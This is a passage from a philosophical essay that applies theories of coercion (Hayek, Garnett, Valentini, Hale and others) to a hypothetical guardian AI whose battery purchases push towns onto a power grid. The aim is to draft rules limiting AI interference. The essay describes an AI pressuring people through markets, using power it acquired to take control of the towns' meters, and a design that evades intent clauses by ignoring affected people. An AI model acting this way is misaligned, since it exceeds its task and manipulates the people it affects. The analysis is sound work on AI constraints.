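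The result also depends on how much one removes. Zimmerman points out that in a competitive labour market, a worker who loses one employer's offer can get the same wage from another, but might do better if no employer made such offers. Suppose ten copies of the guardian AI share the large purchase, and each adds 9 to the yearly cost of local supply. With one copy removed, local supply would still cost 181 and every town would still join. With all ten removed, it would cost 100 and every town would stay local. A judge who examined each copy separately would therefore find that none had changed anyone's choice.

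### When a worse option leaves no reasonable choice

To decide whether an option has become bad enough, Zimmerman compares what happens if Q complies with what happens if Q refuses. Let A be the act that P demands, T the consequence that P threatens and u the value of an outcome to Q. There is coercion only if

u(A and not-T) − u(not-A and T) ≥ n,

where n is a positive number that he calls the coercion-utility threshold. For someone who must choose between her money and her life, the difference is enormous. If the threat is only to tie her shoelaces together, it is negative, because she would rather have tied shoelaces than lose the money. Zimmerman is unsure about a person who must hand over $199 or have ink thrown on a $200 blazer, and he doubts that the threshold can be made precise.

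In the grid example, joining counts as complying. After the large purchase, a town pays 130 if it joins and 190 if it refuses, a difference of 60. After the small purchase, refusing costs 120, so the difference is −10, which is below any positive threshold.

The difference alone is not enough to tell pressure from attraction; one also needs the baseline. Suppose the guardian AI made only the small purchase but subsidised the grid until joining cost 60. The difference would again be 60 and the towns would join, but this would be attraction, because their local supply would cost no more than it did before the subsidy.

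Alan Wertheimer's test for coercion, which Anderson sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has two parts. A proposal coerces if it threatens to make the recipient worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating her rights, and leaves her no reasonable choice but to give in. Both parts require moral judgement. Someone threatened with a beating may have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but the same threat would not make it reasonable to commit murder.

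Like Nozick's conditions, Wertheimer's test does not apply directly to prices, because nobody has made the towns a proposal. A drafter could drop the proposal and keep the rest of the test, but would then have to say why 190 is more than the towns ought to pay. A non-interference clause could give the towns a right against interference, but defining interference as whatever violates that right would be circular. The second part of the test is easier to adapt. A town may reasonably give in, since joining a grid wrongs nobody, so this part depends on whether the town could reasonably be expected to pay 190 instead.

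Joel Feinberg tried to avoid moral judgements altogether. According to Kiener, he looks at how harmful a person considers her alternatives and how much psychological pressure she feels. On this view, an offer can coerce even if the person making it did nothing to create the need for it. In Feinberg's example, a millionaire offers to pay for the treatment that a poor woman's child needs to survive, but only if she has sex with him.

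Pressure of this kind can come from a price as well as from a proposal. But the measure depends heavily on a person's temperament. Anderson notes that someone terrified of pats on the back would count as coerced by the threat of one. Two towns with identical bills could likewise be judged differently if one was proud of its independence and the other had never thought about it. An AI complying with a clause based on Feinberg's account would have to predict people's feelings as well as their costs.

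Serena Olsaretti uses an objective standard instead. As Kiener summarises her view, a threat coerces if it would make someone unacceptably worse off, and a list of needs determines what is unacceptable. This standard is easier to apply to prices than the other two accounts, since one can check what people are left with regardless of how the change reached them. Olsaretti has argued that markets might undermine the voluntariness of people's choices much as threats do. Paying 190 would be an acceptable alternative to joining if a town could find the extra 60 by repainting its offices less often, but not if it had to close its only clinic.

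A list is weak because it omits things people value but do not need. Electricity would surely be on it, but a rich town that preferred to run its own supply and lost it could still get electricity from the grid. The town would have no complaint under the clause unless running one's own supply also counted as a need.

### What the large purchase costs each town

Compared with a world without the guardian AI, a town loses 30 a year if it joins the grid and 90 if it stays local. A moral baseline gives smaller losses if the towns owe something towards the grid's safety. Suppose each town draws on the grid in emergencies and owes a contribution of 20 a year, which would bring the cost of local supply to 120. A town that joins is then only 10 worse off than it ought to be. If it owed 30, it would have lost nothing. So whoever decides what the towns owe also decides whether they have a complaint.

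These figures leave out the benefit the guardian AI is meant to provide. If the ten towns would share the cost of a grid failure equally, the large purchase cuts each town's expected loss from 1,000 a year to 200, a gain of 800, or 770 after the extra 30 for electricity. In the versions of the example where the batteries reduce the risk by themselves, even a town that stayed local at 190 would come out 710 ahead.

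| What is compared | Baseline | Town that joins | Town that stays local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity bill | No guardian AI | 30 worse | 90 worse |
| Electricity bill | Contribution of 20 owed | 10 worse | 70 worse |
| Bill plus expected loss | No guardian AI | 770 better | 710 better |
| Bill plus expected loss | Small purchase | 90 better | 30 better |

There is a good reason to count the averted losses, since a world without the guardian AI would lack its protection as well as its purchases. But the gain of 770 overstates the benefit of the large purchase, because the small one would have brought 680 of it and the extra batteries add only 90. If a failure would hurt only cities that are already on the grid, the towns gain nothing from the protection and lose 30.

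Nozick's rule that the recipient's preference determines the baseline doesn't resolve the problem, because neighbouring towns with the same bills would end up with different baselines. A town that cares only about its bill would prefer a world without the guardian AI. If it also worried about failures, it would prefer a world in which it contributes 20 and the guardian makes the small purchase, since its bill and expected loss would then total 420 instead of 1,100.

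Even with an agreed baseline, measures of welfare and of options can give different results. A welfare measure counts everything that happens to a town, so a large gain in safety outweighs a small rise in its bill. An options measure counts what the town can still choose. The large purchase makes each town 770 better off but also takes away its affordable independent supply. Similarly, a surgeon who cures a patient without asking her improves her health but takes a decision away from her.

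Counting options would miss this, because every town has two both before and after the purchase. The judge has to check what a town can afford. A town that can spend up to 130 a year on electricity could choose either supply before the purchase, but now it can only join. A town that can spend 200 can still choose either, though one is now much less attractive.

The remedy also depends on which measure is used. Paying each town 30 a year would bring its bill back to 100, but its own supply would still cost 60 more than joining. Restoring the original choice would require subsidising local supply by 90 a year per town, or 900 in all. If the batteries reduce the risk by themselves, this subsidy is still less than the 1,000 a year that the extra batteries save, again leaving aside their price.

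Depending on the comparison used, the same facts leave a town anywhere from 90 a year worse off to 770 better off. The judge needs the comparison fixed before a dispute begins, because otherwise each party will choose the one that favours it. The rule should state whether the comparison leaves out only the disputed purchase or everything the AI has done, and whether similar systems count together. (The designer of an impact penalty has to make a similar choice of baseline.) The rule should also state what, if anything, the towns already owe.

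The baseline should be what would have happened without the AI's conduct, which may differ from the situation before it. If the price a town pays for local supply rose from 100 to 130, but a shortage would have raised it to 115 anyway, the town pays 15 more because of the AI, not 30.

Finally, the rule has to specify which options it protects and how large a change in their cost matters, such as a rise of more than half or one that exceeds a set share of a town's budget. A non-interference clause exists to protect choices, so the judge should not let a gain in safety offset the loss of an option when measuring the change. The gain can still count later as a possible justification for what the AI did.

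## Deciding whether coercion requires an intention

With an agreed baseline, a judge can say how much worse off the large purchase left each town. She can't yet say that anyone coerced the towns, because a fire at a battery factory might have raised the price just as much. Many philosophers hold that coercion requires an intention, partly to distinguish the purchase from the fire.

### People and circumstances

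The economist Friedrich Hayek set out one of the best-known versions of this view in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). On his account, someone coerces you by arranging your alternatives so that doing what they want is your least painful option. You still choose, but your choice serves their purposes instead of yours. For Hayek, coercion therefore requires both a threat of harm and the intention to use that threat to bring about certain conduct.

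Hayek did not count side effects as coercion. In his view, someone who borrows the library book you wanted does not coerce you, and neither does someone whose noise drives you away. A person can even know that he will harm you, and that you will change your plans because of it, without coercing you. Hayek thought the same of an employer who pays a miserable wage to a worker nobody else will hire. If nobody created the worker's predicament to make him serve their ends, Hayek held that it affects his freedom no differently from a fire or a flood.

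Hayek's reason is that people use their knowledge by making plans, and whoever controls the facts behind a plan controls the planner. Nature is often unpredictable, but it does not adapt to defeat people's plans. If a family builds a wall against a flood, the water will not rise further in response, whereas a neighbour who wants the family gone can find a way round the wall.

The comparison with a flood is weak in one respect, though, because unlike a river, an AI that knows its purchase will raise the towns' electricity prices can follow a rule against buying. Even if Hayek is right about what coercion is, someone writing rules for AI may have good reason to forbid more than coercion.

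In *Freedom and Coercion*, a reply to his critic Ronald Hamowy, Hayek (1981) states the conditions for coercion more exactly. The coercer must be able to foresee what the other person will do and must want her to do it. A shopkeeper with an attractive price meets both conditions without coercing anyone, so the coercer's action must also leave the other person in a position she regards as worse than the one she would otherwise have been in.

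High prices rarely meet the last condition, because a seller usually adds to the buyer's options. Hayek's exception is the owner of the only working spring in an oasis where people settled expecting water to stay affordable. If they can survive only by doing whatever he demands, he coerces them. To prevent this, Hayek suggested requiring a monopolist to treat all customers alike. A court could enforce that rule without asking about the monopolist's motives.

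In a related argument in *Republicanism* (1997), the political philosopher Philip Pettit counts an obstruction as interference only if it is intentional, or at least the kind of thing someone could sensibly be accused of negligence for. If blameless obstructions counted too, he argues, we would lose the distinction between protecting people from one another and protecting them from chance, incapacity and scarcity. These two kinds of protection call for different measures. If a town cannot afford batteries because lithium is scarce, it needs a new source of supply, but if someone is hoarding lithium to put pressure on the town, the hoarder needs to be restrained.

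Pettit's argument supports a weaker requirement than intent. A builder who leaves an open trench across a footpath interferes with walkers on Pettit's definition, even though he had no aim that concerned them. The danger of confusing other people's acts with bad luck is a reason to exclude blameless effects, but not effects that an agent foresaw or should have foreseen. Laura Valentini drops the intention requirement altogether.

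### Preventing one act and compelling another

Even if coercion requires an intention, people can disagree about what the coercer has to intend. David Miller and Arash Abizadeh disagreed about this in a debate about immigration. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) argued that border controls subject foreigners to coercion too, so foreigners have a right to take part in the democratic process that produces those controls. This challenged the usual view that a state owes a justification for its border policy only to its own members.

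In *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive*, Miller (2010) answers that border controls prevent people from doing something but do not coerce them, because coercing someone means forcing her into a particular act. *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration* (Mendoza 2020) explains that, on this distinction, a state enforcing its immigration policy stops noncitizens from doing one specific thing, such as entering, and leaves their other options open. Miller accepts that this may restrict their freedom but denies that it entitles them to a democratic say. He makes an exception for prevention that leaves someone without an adequate range of valuable options.

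In one of his examples, a couple is deciding where to eat. Jane tells Peter she will go with him to any restaurant except one Thai place. Peter has lost an option, but Jane has not coerced him.

Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, agrees about Jane but points out that she has not threatened force. If she credibly threatened to kill Peter for eating at the Thai place, she would be coercing him, although he would have just as many other restaurants to choose from. Abizadeh adds the case of a contented servant whose master gives him plenty of good options but would beat him if he tried to leave. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, he holds that autonomy requires independence as well as enough options. By threatening force, the master takes away the servant's independence, even though the servant does not want to leave.

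Miller also imagines a Scottish landowner who threatens that anyone who lands on his remote island will be shot. Hardly anyone will want to go there, so it may seem odd to say that he coerces the whole world. Abizadeh replies that he is no more likely to want to commit murder than to land on the island, but the law against murder still threatens him with prison and needs a democratic justification.

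Abizadeh traces the mistake back to Hayek, who held that a law does not coerce people if it is general, impartial and predictable and they can avoid the penalty. Someone who obeys a threat avoids the penalty but not the threat, and the threat may well be why she obeyed. Miller had made the same point against Hayek in 1989.

Abizadeh's position on force is the stronger one. If laws that merely forbid things did not coerce anyone, much of the criminal law would need no democratic justification, and few democrats would accept that. James disputes other parts of Abizadeh's case in *Legitimidade Democrática e Fronteiras Coercivamente Impostas*, including the premise that border laws subject all foreigners to coercion.

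The towns are harder to classify than Peter. The large purchase makes local supply much more expensive and leaves joining the grid as the only affordable option. When someone has only two options, preventing one is the same as compelling the other. But suppose a solar company would supply any town for 140 a year, using no batteries. A town would then choose between the grid at 130, solar at 140 and local supply at 190, and it would be more natural to say that the AI had prevented one option than that it had compelled another. So whether the AI compels the towns or only prevents an option could depend on a company it has never dealt with.

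Miller's exception does not settle the matter, because it does not specify which options to consider. A town that can no longer afford its own electricity supply still decides about its schools, roads and taxes, so its overall range of options looks adequate even though its range of options for electricity does not. A drafter who wants to protect the town's options for electricity has to specify them.

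The distinction between preventing and compelling is more useful when applied to the AI's aim. In the first version of the grid example, the AI aims to get the towns to join, which is a particular act. A slightly different AI might aim only to stop them from running their local generators, perhaps because these disturb the grid, regardless of where they got their electricity afterwards. It would intend to prevent an act but not to compel one, yet the towns would face the same prices. An intent clause that forbade the AI only to "get people to do" things would miss this case, so it should also mention keeping people from doing things.

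Abizadeh's account does not clearly cover the towns either, since nobody threatens them with force. But he allows for coercion without communication. In his view, a secret order that authorises officials to use force against someone subjects her to coercion even if she never hears of it. He accepts that other pre-emptive techniques may count too, and buying up what people need before they can act might be one.

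### Coercion as a wrong and as a bad

Michael Garnett, in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, thinks that disputes about coercion often confuse two concepts. One concept refers to a wrong. If A coerces B in this sense, A has at least presumptively acted wrongly, B is not fully to blame for what she did, or B need not honour the agreement she made. The other refers to something bad in a person's life, that she has had to bend to someone else's will. This can happen even if nobody has violated a right.

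Two of Garnett's cases illustrate the first concept. A private pharmacist charges $50, a fair price, for medicine that a patient urgently needs. A public pharmacist, whose job is to dispense the same medicine free, demands a $50 bribe. Both patients pay because they have little choice, but only the second could demand the money back on the ground of coercion, because only the second had a right to free medicine. Garnett concludes that this concept depends on rights. As he states it, the coercer proposes to violate someone's rights to make them comply, so an intention is already part of the wrong.

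The second concept applies to a man in extreme poverty who sells a kidney for $1,000, far below its market price, to a buyer who did nothing to make him poor. The buyer violates none of the seller's rights, yet many people feel the seller suffers coercion. Garnett agrees, because the seller has to subordinate his purposes to the buyer's.

Garnett rejects the simpler view that coercion is bad because it removes options. Suppose a traveller hands over her money because a highwayman threatens to shoot her. Neither of them knows that he would have collapsed with a heart attack if she had refused. She could have kept both her money and her life, so he removed no option, but he still coerced her. Conversely, a traveller who defies a real threat has lost the option of going on her way unharmed, but she has not given in. Likewise, a town that pays 190 to keep its own supply has lost its cheap electricity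 but has not given in to the AI.

Garnett holds that A subjects B to a foreign will by rigging B's options if three conditions hold:

1. B acts in the belief that this is her only way to avoid something bad enough to pass some threshold.
2. A has intentionally got B to act, by helping to make that belief true or, if it is false, by helping to give it to her.
3. A's reasons for wanting the act are not simply the reasons that move B.

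He leaves the threshold open but suggests something like Raz's idea of personal needs, which are what a person needs to live the life she has or has set out on. The third condition exempts a doctor who gives a painkiller to someone in pain, since both of them want the pain to stop.

In the first version of the grid example, the second and third conditions hold. The AI raises the price to make the towns join, and it does this to keep the grid safe, while the towns join to save 60 a year. Whether the first condition holds depends on what a town would have to give up to pay 190.

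In the second version, the AI does not act to make the towns join, so the second condition fails. But people can also be subject to a will that is not directed at them. Garnett describes a violent husband who lashes out when he does not get his way and is too self-absorbed to notice that his wife arranges her life around his moods. The husband does not subject her to his will, because he isn't using violence to get her to do anything, but she is still subject to it. Garnett regards this as a serious form of unfreedom, though he reserves the word "coercion" for cases where one person actively subjects another to their will.

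The towns could end up in a similar position. Suppose they draw on the grid in emergencies, and the AI buys more batteries whenever demand jumps. The towns notice that battery prices rise after every emergency, so they start going without electricity during power cuts. The AI may have no model of the towns at all, but they now act to avoid triggering its purchases, which gives it the steady demand it favours.

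In the second version, by contrast, the towns join because joining is cheaper, and their joining doesn't satisfy any preference the AI was acting on. Even the broader idea requires some connection between what a person is forced to do and what the other party wants. So on Garnett's account, someone can be subject to a will that isn't directed at her, but only if that will has something to do with her conduct.

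### The coercer's power

Anderson's enforcement approach focuses on how the coercer uses power, so identifying coercion does not require finding a particular choice that it changed. A law against murder is coercive on this view even if everyone who obeys it would have done so without the penalty and everyone else ignores it.

The approach also explains what gives a threat its force, which accounts based on pressure take for granted. If Smith threatens to smash Jones's car with a sledgehammer unless Jones pays him $50, the threat has force only if Jones can't lock the car in a garage, disarm Smith, retaliate or rely on the police. We learn how much power Smith has by asking whether Jones has these options, and we learn little about it from the wording of the demand.

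How someone gets power over another person matters too. Anderson contrasts finding a man in a deep hole with digging the hole and pushing him in. The person who finds him may exploit his bad luck, but the person who pushed him raises a much more serious concern, because he acquired power over the man and then used it to weaken him. Anderson therefore describes coercion partly in terms of an intention to acquire and use such power.

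Some people have power that they never set out to get. A large man could overpower a small, unarmed woman, but they can still deal with each other as equals if he gives her good reason to think that he won't. Anderson thinks this changes once he shows he is willing to use his strength. Similarly, an official who does only what her office requires does not herself coerce anyone, though the state may do so through her. But she may coerce people herself if she uses the power of her office for her own ends.

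In the second version, the guardian AI's purchase leaves it with a large stock of batteries and power over ten towns that it didn't intend to gain. If it then trades batteries for control of the towns' meters, it is using that power to get something outside its task. A judge who considered only why it bought the batteries would find no intended pressure. An intent clause should therefore also cover an AI's reasons for keeping or using an advantage, however it gained that advantage.

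The example may also fail to meet Anderson's conditions for coercion. He accepts that economic power can coerce if one party, or a few acting together, can keep someone from getting crucial goods such as food, water, housing or medical care. He thinks a refusal to trade is usually only an inconvenience when there are many suppliers. The towns can still get electricity from the grid, so he might well deny that the AI coerces them, even in the first version.

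### Double effect and its critics

These accounts of coercion do not by themselves explain why pressuring people deliberately should be worse than pressuring them knowingly as a side effect. The usual moral basis for this distinction is the doctrine of double effect, according to which intended harm is harder to justify than foreseen harm.

Thomas Nagel gives one reason for this in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). If you aim at a harm, it guides what you do, so you have to adjust your plan until the harm comes about. Suppose three of the ten towns decide to pay 190 and stay local. In the first version, the AI has a reason to buy more batteries until those three give in. In the second, it has no such reason, because it has already achieved its goal of a safer grid. Intended pressure can therefore increase when people resist, while a side effect is only as large as the action happens to make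 it.

Warren Quinn, in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (1989), considers the victim instead. Someone we harm as a means has to serve our purposes without having agreed to, unlike the victim of a side effect. The first version is a clear case of harm as a means, since the AI needs the towns' demand to steady the grid and would gain nothing from the extra batteries if the towns did not exist. In the second version, it would gain just as much without the towns.

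Judith Jarvis Thomson objects that intentions are the wrong thing to look at. In *Self-Defense* (1991) she imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. She thinks it would be very strange to tell him that the answer depends on what he would intend, when what he needs to know about is the factory and the hospital. If it turned out that he wanted the children dead, we would think badly of him, but the raid would still be permissible if it was otherwise justified.

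T. M. Scanlon develops the objection in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He distinguishes whether an act is permissible from how the agent decided on it. He argues that intentions bear directly on how the agent decided, and that people mistake this for a bearing on permissibility. Scanlon would still condemn a pilot who bombs civilians to break the enemy's will, but he would do so because the raid has no military target that could justify the deaths, not because of the pilot's intention.

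The same argument can be made about the grid. The extra batteries by themselves make it safer only in the second version, so we can treat the two purchases differently without mentioning the AI's aims.

To test whether the intention itself matters, we have to hold those facts fixed. Suppose the extra batteries would cut the risk to 0.2% by themselves, as in the second version, but the AI wrongly believes they do nothing for the grid and buys them to make the towns join. The purchase, the prices and the safety gain are the same as in the second version, yet an intent clause forbids this purchase and allows that one. Thomson and Scanlon would say that if one is permissible, so is the other, and that the intention shows only that something is wrong with the AI.

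Defenders of double effect can reply that an agent decides on a plan, not merely a movement. The pilot can sensibly ask whether he may kill the children in order to frighten their parents, and the answer can be no even if he may bomb the factory. Quinn's argument also supports this reply, because a complaint about being used is about what someone did to you, not only about his character.

Thomson's objection is somewhat weaker when the agent is an AI. Although it would be odd to tell a pilot to examine his motives before he takes off, an intent clause can sensibly tell a designer that the system must not count pressure on the towns in favour of a purchase when it ranks its options. The designer can follow that instruction before the AI has bought anything.

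Even if intentions reveal only character, an AI's character matters to the people who have to live with it. Scanlon accepts that an agent's intentions help predict what the agent will do. An AI that buys batteries to move the towns will probably do so again where the batteries have no other use. On this defence of an intent clause, however, if the purchase was harmless in itself and the AI's reason was the only fault, the right response is to correct the AI, and the batteries can stay.

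Some philosophers accept the claim, central to double effect, that harming people as a means is harder to justify than harming them as a side effect, but deny that an unjustified harm is less bad because it was a side effect. If a terrorist throws a grenade at one person, knowing that it will also kill a bystander, the bystander's death is no less serious, and most legal systems would treat both deaths as murder. On this view, the AI's intention may help to decide whether the purchase was justified. If it was not, the towns should not be owed less compensation because the AI was only trying to get batteries.

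### The three versions of the large purchase

If coercion requires an intention, only the first version can be coercion. The accounts still differ over what else it takes.

| Account | AI buys to make the towns join | AI foresees that they will join | AI does not model the towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayek | Meets his three conditions | Not coercion | Not coercion |
| Pettit | Interference | Interference if the AI was at fault | Interference if it should have modelled them |
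| Garnett | Coercion if staying local is bad enough | Not coercion | Not coercion |
| Anderson | Coercion only if the AI controls something crucial | Not coercion | Not coercion |

Hayek's entry needs a qualification. The AI foresees that the towns will join, wants them to, and leaves them worse off in their own eyes, at least if they consider only their bills. But Hayek was reluctant to call something coercion when people could do without the thing in question, and the towns can do without local supply.

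The doctrine of double effect does not automatically permit the second version, because its other conditions still apply. The large purchase saves more than it adds to the towns' combined bill, so the gain looks proportionate if money is all that matters. But, leaving aside the price of the batteries, the saving would also cover a subsidy that restored the towns' original choice. The doctrine requires the AI to look for a less harmful way to make the grid safer, and an AI that foresaw the effect on the towns but never considered such a subsidy has not done so. In the first version, the same subsidy would defeat the AI's purpose, because the risk falls only if the towns join.

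In the third version, the AI cannot have weighed the harm to the towns or looked for a way to reduce it. Hayek, Garnett and Anderson would still find no coercion, and only Pettit's allowance for negligence gives the towns grounds for complaint. A developer could therefore satisfy a pure intent clause by building an AI that knows nothing about the people its purchases affect.

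## Deciding whether foresight or effect is enough

Governments can seriously harm people they never think about. When Europe and the United States subsidise their own farmers, farmers in poorer countries may lose their livelihoods, although nobody has threatened them. Valentini uses cases like this in *Coercion and (Global) Justice* (2011) to argue that political philosophers have defined coercion too narrowly. Thomas Nagel and Michael Blake, for example, hold that demands for economic equality arise only among people under the same coercive state, not between countries. Valentini agrees that principles of justice exist to justify coercion, but thinks Nagel and Blake have overlooked much of the coercion that needs justifying.

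### Removing the threat and the intention

Valentini starts from what she calls narrow coercion, in which A intentionally forces B to do something, or not to do it, through a command backed by the threat of sanctions. The definition fits both a gunman who wants a wallet and a state that wants people to obey its laws.

She then argues that coercion matters because it restricts freedom, by which she means the social conditions people need to choose and pursue their own goals. But a threat is only one way to restrict freedom. If a thief secretly takes the money you need for your plans, or someone drags you away by force, you may lose as much as if you had given in to a threat. The person who did it has just as much to justify, so a definition of coercion should not require a threat.

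This doesn't yet show that coercion can be unintentional, since dragging someone away is as deliberate as threatening her. The thief is a less clear case, because he may want only the money and not care about your plans. To remove the requirement of intention, Valentini relies on the claim that people are responsible for the results of their actions if they could have foreseen and avoided them, whether or not they intended them. On her "interactional" definition, A coerces B if A foreseeably and avoidably places non-trivial constraints on B's freedom, compared with the freedom B would have without A's intervention, other things being equal.

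The baseline in this definition is what would have happened otherwise. Valentini rejects a moral baseline, based on what ought to have happened, because it would make justified coercion impossible. If justice requires a criminal to be in prison, he is no less free there than he ought to be, so under a moral baseline his imprisonment would not count as coercion.

The word "foreseeably" makes Valentini's definition broader than a foresight clause, which covers only the pressure an AI actually predicts. Her definition also includes results that an agent failed to predict but could reasonably have foreseen.

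Her responsibility condition draws on Miller's *Constraints on freedom* (1983), where an obstacle makes someone unfree only if another person is responsible for it. Being responsible here means being accountable, so we can fairly judge the person by what they did, even if we conclude that they did nothing wrong. A person can be responsible for an obstacle without intending it, but merely causing it is not enough. If a landslide blocks a road, nobody is accountable, but a builder who dumps rubble there is accountable for blocking it.

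Valentini adopts Miller's view of freedom but not his view of coercion, which is narrower. Miller thinks coercing someone means forcing her into a particular act, as his debate with Abizadeh showed. By his definitions, an AI could make the towns less free without coercing them.

It may be unclear who the responsible agent is when an AI does the buying. Valentini allows for group agents such as companies and states. If an AI cannot answer for its actions, a judge can instead ask what the company running it could have foreseen and avoided.

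### Four cases

Someone leaves home and locks the door, not knowing that her flatmate has forgotten her keys. The flatmate can't get in, but Valentini does not call this coercion, because the person who locked the door could not reasonably have foreseen this outcome. It could count as coercion if the person leaving had seen her flatmate's keys on the hall table.

In another case, a man slips on an icy road despite taking care and injures the person walking beside him. He had no control over his body as he fell, so he could not have avoided the injury, and he has not coerced anyone.

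Valentini does count it as coercion when a chief executive dismisses half of his employees, because he can foresee that this will restrict their freedom and can decide not to do it. He owes the employees an explanation, though he may have a good one. Perhaps they were secretly sabotaging the company. Or perhaps there was a recession and he had no other way to cut costs, and without the dismissals the company would have gone bankrupt and twice as many people would have lost their jobs.

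Valentini treats the lack of any other way to cut costs as a justification for the dismissals, not as something that made them unavoidable. The executive could have avoided them by keeping everyone on and letting the company fail, even though that alternative was worse. Her treatment of the case implies that a result is avoidable if the agent could have refrained from bringing it about, even if the agent had no other way to achieve its aim.

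In the last case, two colleagues are on a tea break and one eats the last biscuit. This foreseeably and avoidably prevents the other from eating it, but the loss is too trivial to count. Cutting off someone's access to food, shelter, education or health care would not be trivial. Valentini gives no threshold and expects people to agree about many cases. A drafter can't rely on that agreement, because the cases that reach a judge will often be those people disagree about, such as a town that pays 30 more a year for electricity and no longer runs its own supply.

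### Coercion through rules

Suppose the dismissed employees have no unemployment insurance and must take any job they can get, however unfair its terms. The chief executive acted justly, and no other single agent put them in this position. Valentini thinks their loss of freedom still needs justifying, so she adds a second type of coercion, which she calls systemic. Rules coerce in this sense if they foreseeably and avoidably leave some people less free, in more than trivial ways, than they would be without the rules. The rules may be laws, customs or stable patterns of behaviour, and a market usually combines all three.

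A system of rules is not an agent that can answer for its effects, so responsibility falls on the people who support it by complying. In a slave society, this includes people who own no slaves. If every society practised slavery, these people would have nowhere else to go, and Valentini would not blame them as long as they did what they reasonably could to end the injustice, but she would still hold them liable to compensate the slaves.

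The baseline is harder to choose for a system than for a single act. Nobody could lead an autonomous life without rules, so one has to compare the existing rules with different ones, and there are many candidates. Valentini thinks that the choice often matters less than it seems, since under most alternatives at least some people would be freer than they are now. She accepts the odd consequence that a democracy counts as coercive even if the alternative is a dictatorship, because the dictator would be freer under a dictatorship. The democracy owes him a justification, though it can easily give one. But if nearly every large system of rules is coercive, the definition doesn't help anyone decide which systems to worry about.

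It is more useful for the ten copies of the guardian AI that share the large purchase. Removing any one copy would change no town's choice, so each operator could dismiss its own contribution as trivial. But if all ten follow the same purchasing rule, we can compare the present with a world without that rule, where local supply would cost 100. The rule is then coercive if a price rise of 90 is not trivial, and everyone who runs a copy shares the responsibility.

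### Coercion in every sale

*Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (Hale, 1923) goes much further. In it, Robert Hale, a law professor at Columbia University, reviewed a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted the government to prevent private compulsion and otherwise leave most economic matters alone. Hale argued that Carver's system was full of coercion, though it seemed to involve very little.

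The argument begins with property law, which forbids people to use an owner's goods without his consent, even peacefully. The owner can charge for that consent, so someone who pays five cents for a bag of peanuts is paying to have a legal prohibition lifted. A worker with no money faces the same kind of prohibition on almost everything he could live on. No law orders him to take a job, but the law forbids him to eat other people's food, farm their land or use their machines, so he has to accept some employer's terms or starve.

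Customers can also put pressure on an employer by keeping their money, and workers by refusing to work, so he may pay high wages to escape the harm they could cause him. Hale concludes that people's incomes depend on their relative power to coerce one another. He adds that calling an act coercive does not condemn it. He also doesn't think a payment is voluntary merely because people could do without what they are buying. A smoker can escape a tobacco tax by giving up tobacco, but the tax is still compulsory, and Hale thinks the same is true of the manufacturer's price.

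Hale then examines the distinctions people use to exempt ordinary bargaining from counting as coercion, such as the one between threatening to harm someone and promising to help. Suppose a driver tells a man that for $1,000 he will take care not to run him over, and that otherwise he will do nothing. The driver is offering to help, but most people would call this a threat because he already has a duty to take care.

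Perhaps coercion means demanding something from someone in return for not violating a duty. If the duty is legal, every legal system forbids private coercion by definition, so it is pointless to ask whether a particular one does. If the duty is moral, calling the pressure coercive only repeats the judgement that it was wrong, so it can't be a reason for that judgement.

Hale also rejects motive as a test. Suppose a man plans to open a shop, and the owner of the shop next door pays him not to. People might call his plan a threat if he made it only to get the money, but not if he really wanted to run the shop. Hale thinks this distinction rests on a moral judgement about whether the man should be paid for giving up his plan. That question is separate from whether his neighbour paid under pressure.

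But motive can matter apart from what anyone deserves. On the argument from Nagel discussed earlier, a man who wants only the money has a reason to increase the pressure if his neighbour refuses to pay, while a man who wants to run a shop will just open it. Hale shows that the pressure is real in both cases, but not that a rule should treat them alike.

Even Hale does not count every kind of pressure as coercion. A slave owner may feed his slaves only because hungry people work badly. Hale attributes this to the impersonal facts of nature, since nobody's will influences the owner. An employer who pays high wages, by contrast, is giving in to what his workers want.

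The most obvious objection to Hale is that he finds coercion almost everywhere. Zwolinski, in *Are markets coercive?* (2026), argues that Hale's view therefore cannot distinguish the arrangements worth criticising from the rest. The view applies to rights over our own bodies as much as to property, so, as Zwolinski points out, it implies that someone who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the patient who will die without it.

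Hale could accept this, since he did not use the word "coercion" to condemn anything. He thought that transferring control of a factory from its owner to public officials would change who imposed the constraint but not the amount of it. The objection is more damaging to people who quote him to condemn markets.

Zwolinski keeps a factual definition of coercion but holds that its moral significance depends on how important the lost options are, what alternatives remain and how directly the pressure acts on the person. A worker who must choose between destitution and the only employer in a company town suffers serious coercion, while one with many possible employers and a safety net suffers very little. The ten towns are probably nearer the mild end, because they can still get electricity for 30 more a year and the pressure reaches them only through prices. Their position would be worse if the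 grid's operator could raise the price above 130 at will.

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin is well known for defending freedom as non-interference, but he is sometimes closer to Hale than that suggests. He wrote that the criterion of oppression is the part a person believes others play in frustrating his wishes, directly or indirectly, "with or without the intention of doing so". Similarly, he argued that someone who can't afford bread will call herself unfree, and not merely poor, only if she accepts a theory that blames her poverty on other people's arrangements. Likewise, the towns might think of higher battery prices as bad luck until they learned who had been buying the batteries.

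In the same essay, however, Berlin says that coercion implies deliberate interference. So he supports the claim that unintended obstruction can make people less free, but not that it coerces them. He also refers to what people believe, but the towns could be wrong about why prices rose, so a judge would have to determine what happened instead.

### Whether the dispute is only about a word

Valentini (2014), in *Two Pictures of the Global-justice Debate*, calls her notion of coercion "somewhat heterodox". Under it, a company coerces the employees it dismisses in a recession, which most people would not say. She replies that calling the dismissals coercive means only that they need a justification, which they may have. She adds that she is not trying to capture how people ordinarily use the word. Philosophers disagree so much about coercion, she argues, that nobody can reject a new definition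 simply because it departs from common usage.

In *The Third Wave of Theorizing Global Justice* (2013), Wollner thinks that Valentini stretches the concept of coercion too far. In his view, a coercer replaces the victim's ends with his own, which is generally thought to require intending the consequences. The combined effect of many people's separate actions therefore coerces nobody if none of them intends it. Wollner agrees that a dismissed worker may have lost freedom in a way that requires justification, and that the employer wrongs her if it has no justification, but he sees no need to call this coercion. Valentini widens the definition because she assumes that questions of justice arise only where there is coercion, and Wollner points out that she could give up that assumption instead.

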